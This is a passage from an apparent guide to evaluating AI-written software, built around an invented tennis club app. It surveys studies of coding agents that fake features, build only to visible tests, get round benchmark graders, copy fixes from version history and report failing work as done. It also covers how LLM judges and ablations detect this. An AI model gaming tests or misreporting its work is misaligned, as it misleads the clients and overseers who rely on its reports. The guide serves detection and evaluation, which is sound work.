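Suppose the evaluator has a copy of the club's app with ten test members, seven of whom have paid. She switches off the payment service and opens the manager's page, and all ten members now show as "paid". Some part of the code is showing "paid" for members who haven't paid, and she has to find it.

### What can stand in for a feature

| In the code | Example at the club | Does it mislead the manager? |
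|---|---|---|
| A marked stub | The refunds page reads "not built yet", and the agent's report lists it as missing | No, this is a disclosed gap |
| A silent stub | The payment function always returns "paid", and the report says payments work | Yes |
| Hard-coded or sample data | The manager's page lists invented members with invented payment dates | Yes, unless the page labels them as samples |
| A swallowed error | The app can't reach the payment company, hides the error and shows "paid" | Yes, whenever the connection fails |
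| Stored answers for known tests | The app returns the right fee for the five members in the visible tests and zero for anyone else | Yes |
| Unused code | The app contains a complete refund module that no page calls | Only if the report counts refunds as delivered |

The last column depends on what the manager would wrongly believe after using the app and reading the report, whatever the agent intended.

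Catching an error is often good practice, since one failed connection shouldn't crash the whole app. The problem is what the app shows next. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of AI-written tools for construction safety, treats silent failures as a different kind of risk from crashes. A crash makes it immediately obvious that the tool is unusable, while a silent failure lets wrong results affect later decisions. In the club example, a silent failure would lead the manager to stop chasing three people who owe money.

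Unused code can also be hard to recognise, because some of it runs. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules of an AI system whose documentation advertised mechanisms from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind". The audit distinguishes between dead code, which the running program never reaches, code that runs every time without affecting the output, and code that runs but ignores the input it should use. The club's app might fetch every payment record and then display "paid" whatever the records contain. A tool that lists which lines have run would mark the fetching code as used, so the evaluator has to trace the payment data through to the screen.

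### Why the evaluator should leave intent out

Benchmark audits also distinguish effect from intent. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't really solve the task. This can happen innocently when the tests are too weak to catch wrong work. They call it a violation only if the log shows how the agent got round the check, that it did so knowingly, and that doing so helped its grade. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 passes into earned, unearned and violation. They agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in every disagreement. People can therefore disagree about these labels even when they have the whole log.

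Sometimes the person giving the instructions intends the padding. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes student projects with a target of 100,000 lines of code. Three of them contained generated code that the application never used. In one, the agent proposed a script to generate functions and raised their number from 1,500 to 4,000 per file, without pointing out that nothing would call them. In another, the agent warned that numbered filler files would be "artificial inflation", but a day later the student added about 104,000 lines of "generated content packs". An evaluator looking only at the finished code would find padding in both projects, but couldn't tell whether the agent had proposed it or warned against it.

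She should therefore write "the page shows 'paid' when the service is off" rather than "the agent faked the payments". The first statement is enough to fail criterion 8, and anyone can check it.

### Five ways to find the cause

A text search for placeholders takes a few minutes. The evaluator searches for terms such as "TODO", "not implemented", "placeholder", "sample" and "mock", and for any member names that were in the app before she entered her own. She also looks for functions that only return a fixed value, and for error handlers that are empty or return a normal-looking result. A silent stub may contain none of these words, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the code has no stubs.

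Most hits in the test folder will be harmless. Programmers replace the payment company with a stand-in so that tests don't charge real cards, and "fake" is an ordinary name for one type of stand-in. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, in 496 projects where agents had added stand-ins to the tests, agents had added a "fake" in 32% and other contributors had in 57%.

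A legitimate stand-in can still hide a fault. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that retries when the bank doesn't respond. In the test, the stand-in bank times out once and then approves the payment. A correct function stops after those two calls, but a faulty one calls the bank a third time. Both return "true", so a test that checks only the result passes both. The test has to count the calls to catch the fault, which at the club might mean charging a member twice. The evaluator should also check that the product doesn't contain any stand-ins left over from the tests.

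**Faked features can be found by tracing the code from the button to the stored data.** For a payment, this means following the code from the member's click to the request it sends, the function that receives the request, the call to the payment company, the database record and the manager's page. In a faked feature, at least one of these steps is missing or isn't connected to the next. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems for generating websites often build only the visible part. In one of its examples, a visitor can submit a form and see a success notice although the site has no database.

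A browser agent runs the benchmark's 647 interface tests. A pass counts only if the database log from the same session shows the reads and writes that the action needed. The club's evaluator can do the same check by keeping the log open while she clicks. If "Payment received" appears on the screen but nothing new appears in the log, the app hasn't saved the payment.

**The evaluator can change the input and see whether the output changes.** She adds an eleventh member with a made-up name and no payments, then pays an odd amount, such as £37.41, as somebody else. If the list is fixed, neither the new member nor the new payment will appear. New inputs also expose stored answers, as the hidden tests did with the lookup-table compiler.

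In her test copy, she **cuts off the service the feature depends on** by blocking the connection to the payment company. The request doesn't specify what the page should do then, so the app may show the last saved status or a notice that it can't update, but it must not mark an unpaid member as paid. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter version of this check in one of its benchmark tasks, a copy of the chat program Slack. The grader shuts down Redis, the program that passes messages between the app's servers, and messages must still get through by another route within five seconds, as the specification requires.

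An evaluator can check whether a feature is faked by **disabling the code that supposedly implements it**. For example, the evaluator changes the payment-status function to return "unpaid" for everybody, clears any saved results and reloads the page. If the page doesn't change, its contents come from somewhere else.

The last three checks together usually identify the cause:

| What fills the manager's page | New unpaid member, service on | New unpaid member, service off | Status function returns "unpaid" |
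|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of names | Missing | Missing | No change |
| A stub that always returns "paid" | Paid | Paid | Everyone unpaid |
| Working code with a swallowed error | Unpaid | Paid | Everyone unpaid |
| A second copy of the payment code, inside the page | Depends on the copy | Depends on the copy | No change |
| Working code that handles the error | Unpaid | Unpaid, or a notice | Everyone unpaid |

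In the invented case, the eleventh member shows as unpaid while the service is on and as paid once it is off. The app has a real payment check that swallows an error, and the builder can probably fix that in one line. If the app had used a hard-coded list instead, the club would have no payment feature to repair.

### A library that the tests never touched

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, June 2026) repeatedly found copies like the second one in that table. Agents in the experiment had to rebuild a Microsoft component that displays a table of data, with rows that users can select and columns they can sort and resize. The original runs on React, a framework for web interfaces, and the agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular. Their version had to be a library, meaning a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own applications. The agents could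 read the original's source code, so the specification left little to interpret.

The researchers used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 in nine runs and GPT-5.5 in the other nine. They graded every run with the same 222 browser tests, all of which the original passes. There were three conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests as often as it liked, and its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
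- The agent could run the tests, and the instructions left out that warning and some of the other guidance.

Agents with access saw only the name of each test and whether it passed. In every condition, the task description required reusable building blocks and ruled out a one-off demonstration.

A library displays nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran against a demo page. After grading, the researchers checked whether that page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They called a function unused if the library contained it but the page had its own copy, and absent if the library didn't contain it.

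| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with unused or absent functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with gaps. They had written their own tests of individual functions, which didn't cover clicking and dragging in a browser. With the tests, scores were almost perfect, but in 7 of the 12 runs part of the requested library was unused or missing. The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library resembled those built without the tests.

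The agents' notes suggest how this happened. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the program that runs the tests. In another run, the agent delivered everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, so a programmer who wanted to use the sorting code in another application would have had nothing to install. Its closing report still listed "standalone table primitives".

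Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test". They don't regard it as cheating, because the tests were fair, the test code was hidden and a proper library would have passed them all. In the classification above, it is either unused code that the agent's report presented as delivered, or missing code. Without the tests, each Claude run included ten or eleven test files of its own and the file needed to publish the library. None of the six Claude runs with the tests included either, even those that used their libraries properly.

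### The no-op ablation

To confirm that a function was unused, the researchers replaced the library's code for it with code that does nothing (a no-op) and reran the relevant tests. Removing a part to find out what depends on it is called ablation.

Column resizing gives the clearest comparison between two runs that both scored 222. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, because the demo page had its own resizing code. In the Claude run, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The researchers did the same with all twelve functions they had classed as unused, and no test results changed. As controls, they disabled three functions that the demo pages did use, and tests failed each time.

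The controls matter because tests might also still pass after such a change if they never checked the function. Testers knew about this problem long before coding agents. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) removed all the logic from one method at a time to find pseudo-tested methods, which are those where the removal makes no test fail. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%. The resizing tests in Ma and colleagues' experiment could detect missing code, since 12 of them failed when Claude's library stopped working.

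For a function that returns yes or no, the usual method is to try both answers. The evaluator would make the club's payment function return "paid" for everyone, run the tests, then repeat with "unpaid". If the tests pass with "paid" for everyone, they have never included a member who owes money, which would also explain why nobody noticed the fault when the payment service was off.

### How far eighteen runs can go

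The experiment shows that agents can build to the test, but Ma and colleagues leave open how common this is. It happened in seven of twelve runs (58%), though with so few runs the true rate for these agents on this task could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 81%. The models also differed widely, with the problem appearing in five of the six GPT-5.5 runs with tests and two of the six Claude runs. The study covers one task and one agent program, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

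The zero for runs without tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Those agents delivered no demo page, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected the two. As a result, unused functions couldn't show up in these runs. One of these Claude libraries had no component for arrow-key navigation, yet the results count keyboard navigation as present. The scores are approximate too. When the researchers corrected one demo page, that run's score fell from 170 to 148, and they estimate that errors of up to eight tests per run remain.

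None of this affects the ablation, which used only what the agents had delivered. As a simple precaution, anyone who orders a reusable part could write a small application that uses it and run the tests on that application instead of on the builder's demo.

### How often agents try to get round the checks

Nobody has measured how often agents fake features in general, but several studies have counted attempts to game a grader. SWE-Marathon, by Desai and colleagues, ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, five times per task, for 1,300 runs in total. With the help of a language model that rated each log for suspicious behaviour, it found at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file, in 13.8% of runs. This figure may include agents that took such a step and then did the work properly. In 132 runs (10.2%), the delivered work itself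 contained a way round the checks, and none of these runs passed.

GPT-5.5 delivered a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Bypass attempts were most common in tasks that rebuild existing software. The club's app has no original to copy, so the overall rate may not apply to it.

Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because an agent can fit its work to the checks without leaving a trace. The same problem weakens the finding that no bypass succeeded, since a bypass that fooled both the grader and the audit would have counted as an honest pass.

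More recent figures vary even more. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found confirmed violations on 24% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those Claude Fable 5 passed. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the fall is an artefact, because a model that stops copying an answer may fail the task and drop out of the count. But on the 36 tasks both Fable models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%.

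In many of these violations, the agent found the original fix in the project's version history. A copied fix can work perfectly, so the figures don't measure how often the resulting software is fake. They also depend heavily on how much opportunity the tasks give for violations. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of its SWE-Bench Pro tasks but only 13% of its tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The evaluator can't use these figures to predict whether the club's builder has faked something, but violations are common enough to justify an hour of checking.

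### Using an LLM judge as a detector

An LLM judge could read far more of the code than the evaluator has time to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such judges with two other ways of catching agents that game their tests. It used 154 hard problems from programming contests and let the agents read and edit the visible tests.

Hidden tests were a mixed success. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven had gamed the tests and three relied on shortcuts that don't work in general, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcut solutions passed the hidden tests too. Checking for edited or deleted test files also raised false alarms. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

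The judges, which read the problem and the finished code, did better. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the 308 submissions they judged included only 12 true cases, and the paper's percentages imply that only about four of those were on the clear problems. People also mainly reviewed submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably not have been counted.

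One of GPT-5's mistakes shows why a flagged function needs a closer look. The program calculated its result correctly, then compared it with a list of expected answers such as 33.4 and 929.0. The comparison looks like cheating, but the program used it only to print the number of decimal places that the tests required.

Judges did much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 agent sessions. In 268, the agent games its task in one or more of 54 ways, and the other 249 are honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but the score is a macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on the gamed and honest sessions. On an even split,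 random guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest session, but it missed most of the gamed ones.

In some of the missed cases, the judge cleared the agent because the user in the conversation had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. In others, it dismissed a hard-coded solution as poor engineering. An agent may well mention mid-session that it has put in sample data, but this doesn't help a manager who sees only the final report.

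The two studies use very different tests. One uses contest solutions, which fit in one file, and hard-coded answers stand out. TRACE uses long conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 and reviewed by three engineers. Claude was told to make the gaming subtle, so real cases may be easier to spot. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large projects, so an evaluator shouldn't count on near-perfect results with a whole booking app.

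She can still improve her chances by giving the judge the code without the agent's explanations, since the conversation misled the judges in TRACE. Comparison helped, so she can also include the booking code, which she has already tested, alongside the payment code. As with any other failing grade, the judge should back each suspicion with something she can try in the app herself, such as adding a member who has never paid.

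## Judging whether the code can be maintained and extended

Once the builder has fixed the swallowed error, the invented app passes all of the evaluator's checks. The following spring, the club takes over a neighbouring club with four courts, its own members and its own manager. If the code reads its courts from one database table, adding the new ones may take a day. If the builder typed "courts 1 to 6" into the timetable, the booking form and the cancellation code, somebody has to find and change every copy. Nobody could have seen this difference by using the app before the takeover.

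Maintainability is how easily people or agents can change a program without breaking it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark whose tasks and standards come from open-source maintainers. One task asks for a new function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The function currently prints to the error output too, so the program behaves correctly. But if a developer later makes the function write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. Under the task's rubric, this is a reason to reject the change.

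### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared test results with a manual review of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

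That result sounds worse than it is, because 11 of the 15 patches had already failed the tests. Only four passed, and if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring one of the four up to standard, about a third of the original working time, so the agent had still done useful work.

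In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of these patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency by dividing each model's score by this 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

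The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. So part of the gap comes from bugs that the tests missed. The comparison with people is also uneven, since human developers could revise their patches after feedback and the agents had one attempt. METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code.

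Newer models still often write code that passes behaviour tests but falls short on quality. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of tasks, but passed them and met the code quality standard on only 34.7%. The older Opus 4.8 managed about 44% and 30.5%, so the newer model gained about 18 points on behaviour but only about 4 on behaviour and quality together. Language models judge the quality, so the size of the gap depends partly on how strict they are.

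### Whether maintainability belongs in the verdict

METR points out that many projects don't need the standards of a large library with hundreds of contributors. Someone building a prototype alone may get further by accepting untidy code and fixing problems as they appear. The owner could also have an agent build a replacement app next spring, but the club would then have to move its bookings and payments into it without losing any.

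Whether people can follow the code may still matter even if agents maintain it, though some argue otherwise. METR thought in 2025 that readability was somewhat unlikely to become unimportant, because good structure and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a growing project. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agents did only about 17% of the maintenance on files they had created. AI-written files also received fewer and smaller changes than human-written ones, perhaps because they needed fewer or because developers avoided code they found hard to understand.

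Two experiments tested whether agents have more trouble with code that agents wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real projects and had agents write them again, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. It succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Most standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest warning signs were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

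Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agents' completion rate on later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers'. But two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed tests from earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all those tests and the next change had not already been made, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference within the margin of error.

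The studies disagree about agent code that passes its tests. This may be because the tests Patel and colleagues used missed changes in behaviour that mattered later. For instance, a booking function might accept an empty member name, and nobody would notice until a new feature needed the name. If that explanation is right, faulty behaviour causes the next agent more trouble than ugly code does. Neither study had people do the later work, though. The developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' sequences were also smaller than adding a second club would be, with a median length of only 17 lines.

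If the club plans to keep the app for years and doesn't know who will change it, maintainability therefore belongs in the verdict.

### What happens over successive requests

In both experiments, the agents worked within projects that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts agents from an empty folder, so they have to build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

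At each step, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. The specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, and the agent cannot see any of the tests.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For a function *f*, the cyclomatic complexity CC(f) counts the independent routes through it, which is roughly the number of decisions plus one, and SLOC(f) is its length in lines. Then

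mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose the club's app has a 100-line booking function with a complexity of 16, which gives it a mass of 160. Two other functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4, have a mass of 20 apiece. Erosion is 160/200, or 0.8.

Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

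Verbosity = lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both / all lines

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper would have been enough. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, describes another problem in which agents write a calculation at the first step and are told to use it at the fifth, but often rewrite it from scratch and get it wrong.

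Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. The instructions may explain part of this gap, because the researchers asked the agents for a program that meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions made the initial code cleaner but did little to slow its decline.

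Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models:

| Model and effort setting | Steps at which every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

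The pass rates are low partly because each step includes the tests from all earlier steps, so one unfixed mistake can make the rest of a problem's steps fail. GPT-6 Astra passed only three more of the 196 steps than GPT-5.5. Its code is much less verbose than GPT-5.5's but more eroded. With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code but didn't pass more steps.

Erosion is a poor guide to whether the next change will work. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate at the next step and 0.167 with that step's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). An agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting a tangled function into pieces that each stay under the threshold. The evaluator can use a high erosion score to decide which file to read first, but she shouldn't reject an app because of it.

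### Whether another agent can understand the code

*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026) measures how easily a newcomer can work out what a program is meant to do. One agent writes a small database or web framework from a hidden specification. Another agent, the finder, sees only the finished code and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about the intended behaviour and design. If finders can answer reliably, Lin compares how many bytes they had to read. Less reading suggests that the design is easier to find in the code.

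Twelve combinations of model and effort setting served as both builders and finders. On the 41 programs that compiled, finders answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, but agents that saw the questions without any code scored 97.2%. They could evidently guess the answers from general engineering knowledge, so the accuracy figure is almost useless for judging the code. When Lin removed the answer options from eight questions, agents answered 38 of 48 correctly with the code and 13 of 48 without it.

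The amount of reading did differ. Among builders at high effort, GPT-5.5's programs required on average about 3% more reading than the least demanding program for the same finder and task, while those from GPT-5.4-mini, the next best, required 32% more. But a finder that can guess an answer may stop reading early, which makes this measure less reliable too. Lin also doesn't claim that the measure shows how well people could maintain the code.

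The evaluator can adapt the method by asking open questions about choices specific to the club's app. She might ask a fresh agent, "How many days ahead can a member book, and where would you change that?" The agent can't answer this from general knowledge of booking apps, and she can check its answer by making the change.

### Asking for one realistic change

For the club, the most direct test of maintainability is to add the second club. The evaluator writes a request for four more courts with their own members and manager. Neither manager may see the other club's payments, and nothing should change for the first club's members. She then takes these steps:

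1. Save a copy of the delivered app and run all the existing tests on it.
2. Give the code and the request to a fresh agent or developer who hasn't seen the builder's conversation or her hidden tests.
3. Record the working time and the files changed.
4. Run the old tests again, followed by new hidden tests for the second club.

Like her hidden tests, the request stays secret until delivery. These invented results compare the two versions of the app:

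| | Courts in one table | Courts typed into each page |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 25 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Files touched | 5 | 19 |
| Old tests broken | 0 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| New tests passed | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The broken tests deserve the most weight, because Pan and colleagues traced much of the agents' later trouble to earlier tests left failing. She still has to check each one, because a change can make an old test obsolete. A test that expects exactly six courts in the whole database should now fail, but one that expects the first club's manager to see six courts should still pass.

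The time a change takes depends on the agent as well as the code, so she can repeat the change a few times from the saved copy and take the median, using the same agent for every app she compares. The number of files edited is the weakest measure, because an app written as one enormous file would always get the best score, 1. Looking at the edits themselves is more useful, because if the agent had to make the same edit in twelve places, the next developer will probably have to as well.

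The original request never mentioned a second club, so the app shouldn't fail for not supporting one. The test only estimates how much work such a change would take. A single change also tests only one way of extending the app, and an app that can easily support a second club may still be hard to extend to charge for guests. Some benchmarks, such as ViBench 2.0, extend products through many feature requests, but for one small app, two or three changes are probably enough.

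### Requirements that users rarely state

Clean code can still be unsafe. Orlanski and colleagues cite research showing that overall complexity can fall while security vulnerabilities rise. The club's request doesn't mention security, data loss or speed, so the evaluator needs a few checks for them:

- For security, she logs in as an ordinary member and enters the address of the manager's payment page directly. The app must refuse. Once the second club exists, its manager must be refused the first club's payments in the same way. She also checks that the database doesn't contain readable passwords.
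- For data loss, she restores a backup on a clean machine and compares the bookings and payments with the originals. She repeats the comparison after installing the two-club version on a copy of the club's data, since the update may alter the tables that hold them.
- For speed under load, she fills the app with a year of invented bookings and has 100 simulated members open the timetable at once, as might happen when a new week becomes available. She agrees on an acceptable waiting time with the manager beforehand.

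If only the speed check fails, the club can start with a few members while the builder fixes the problem. The app should not go live if payment details are exposed or a backup won't restore.

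## Reaching a verdict from incomplete evidence

Before any repairs, the first version of the club's app double-booked courts, failing criterion 9, and showed everyone as "paid" whenever it couldn't reach the payment company, failing criterion 8. It passed the other 14 of the evaluator's 16 stated and implied criteria, and that 87.5% pass rate makes the app sound nearly finished despite these failures.

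A partial score is the share of checks that a product passes. A product meets strict completion only if it passes every required check. The app has a good partial score but fails strict completion, and the manager still needs to know whether the club can use it.

### Why a product that passes 98% of its tests may not work

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports both the share of test plans passed and the share of builds that fully worked, meaning they passed every plan. Agents built 17 web products that imitate widely used software, each through a series of feature requests (241 in total). A browser agent tested only the finished versions, using 544 test plans. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds fully worked.

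Much of this gap arises because a fully working product has to pass every one of its plans, and the products have 32 plans each on average. If a model passes each plan 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all 32 only 52% of the time (0.98^32 ≈ 0.52). For a 90% chance of a fully working product, it would have to pass each plan 99.7% of the time.

Failures usually aren't independent. Suppose a model builds each of the 17 products once and fails 11 of the 544 plans, which is about 2%. If those failures fall in 11 different products, only 6 products fully work (35%). If they all come from one broken login page, 16 products work (94%). For the same share of plans passed, more products fully work when failures cluster. In ViBench 2.0, 65% of products fully work, which is somewhat more than independent failures would predict from a 98% plan pass rate. This is consistent with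 clustering, although the two figures may belong to different models.

Because failures cluster, an evaluator with one app can't reliably estimate the number of faults from the number of failed checks. One repair might fix all 11 failures. A failure also makes others nearby more likely, so she should test more around anything that breaks.

Strict scores can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds of the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. With 32 independent plans per product, the pass rate on each plan would only have to rise from about 90% to 98% to produce that jump. Still, the jump matters more than the steady improvement in pass rate to a client who can't repair software.

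The first version of ViBench had 15 applications. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of its builds fully right on the first try and GPT-5.2 got 42%. Seven of nine models did worse when extending their own code than when extending a clean reference app, and in ViBench 2.0 the agent builds every product on its own earlier work. *Vibe Check* (Vaezipoor) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 87.8% by May 2026 on 24 applications built from scratch. Vaezipoor works for an investor in Replit, which co-developed the benchmark and uses it to choose models for its platform.

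### More tests passed, no more work completed

The two measures are much further apart in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which gave agents 101 development assignments in real software projects. Each agent worked in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who held many of the requirements. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the assignments in more detail. An agent started from a note of just over 200 words, had to collect requirements from about six colleagues, and had eight hours to finish. The reference solutions added nearly 3,000 lines of code on average. An assignment counted as complete only if all its tests passed.

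| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Which of the first two models ranks higher depends on the measure, but both differences are small enough to be chance. If each assignment had only ten tests and an agent independently passed each test 63% of the time, it would complete about 1% of assignments (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). Assignments this large probably have more than ten tests, so the passes must be concentrated in the few assignments that the agents completed or nearly completed.

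Xuan also gave two models the complete requirements at the start. Their share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. This can happen if, for example, an agent passes 15 of an assignment's 20 tests instead of 12. The three extra behaviours would help a company with its own engineers, who could add the last five. The tennis club has no engineers, so it would still have an app that doesn't work.

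Opus 5.5 evidently failed for reasons besides missing information. Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% concerned a requirement the agent already knew. In 49 runs it stopped with work still open. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. A language model played the colleagues, and real colleagues might have answered differently, but that wouldn't explain why the agent reported failing work as done.

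Work on payments may have a similar gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score on a Stripe benchmark of payment integrations was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### When to use a partial score

A partial score is better for comparing builders because it can detect small differences. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, tested whether a strong model builds better apps if it hands some of the work to a cheaper one. They scored ten apps from the first ViBench from 0 to 100 on their test plans. With their method, the average rose from 70.2 to 78.5. A strict score on ten apps can only move in steps of ten points per run, so it could easily have missed that difference. They ran each method three times because building and grading vary from run to run.

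For a single large delivery, a list of working features is more useful than an overall verdict or a test pass rate. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks have a median of 74,000 lines of code, points out that an overall verdict doesn't show how much works, while a pass rate can overstate it. It specifies each library feature by feature and records which features depend on others. At the club, the evaluator might report that cancelling works, that booking works unless two members' bookings collide, and that the payment page is unreliable. Vetto publishes the share of programs that pass every test, the share that pass almost every test, and the average score side by side.

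Neither measure alone distinguishes a spelling mistake from a double booking. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) combines the two by giving each solution a weighted score for its rubric items, but a zero if it fails any "blocking" item. The evaluator can do the same with the criteria she and the manager marked as critical.

She may also want to reject the app if it does anything it must never do. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) had agents work through 56 simulated office days and counted a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. If the club's app showed members' payment details to strangers, no number of working features would make up for it.

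### Mistakes by the grader

Requiring every plan to pass also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of plans at random, the chance that a perfect product passes all 32 is 0.99^32, or about 72%, so the grader rejects about 28% of perfect products.

Grading each plan three times and taking the majority verdict helps a lot if the mistakes are independent. A majority wrongly fails a plan only if at least two of the three gradings do, which has a probability of

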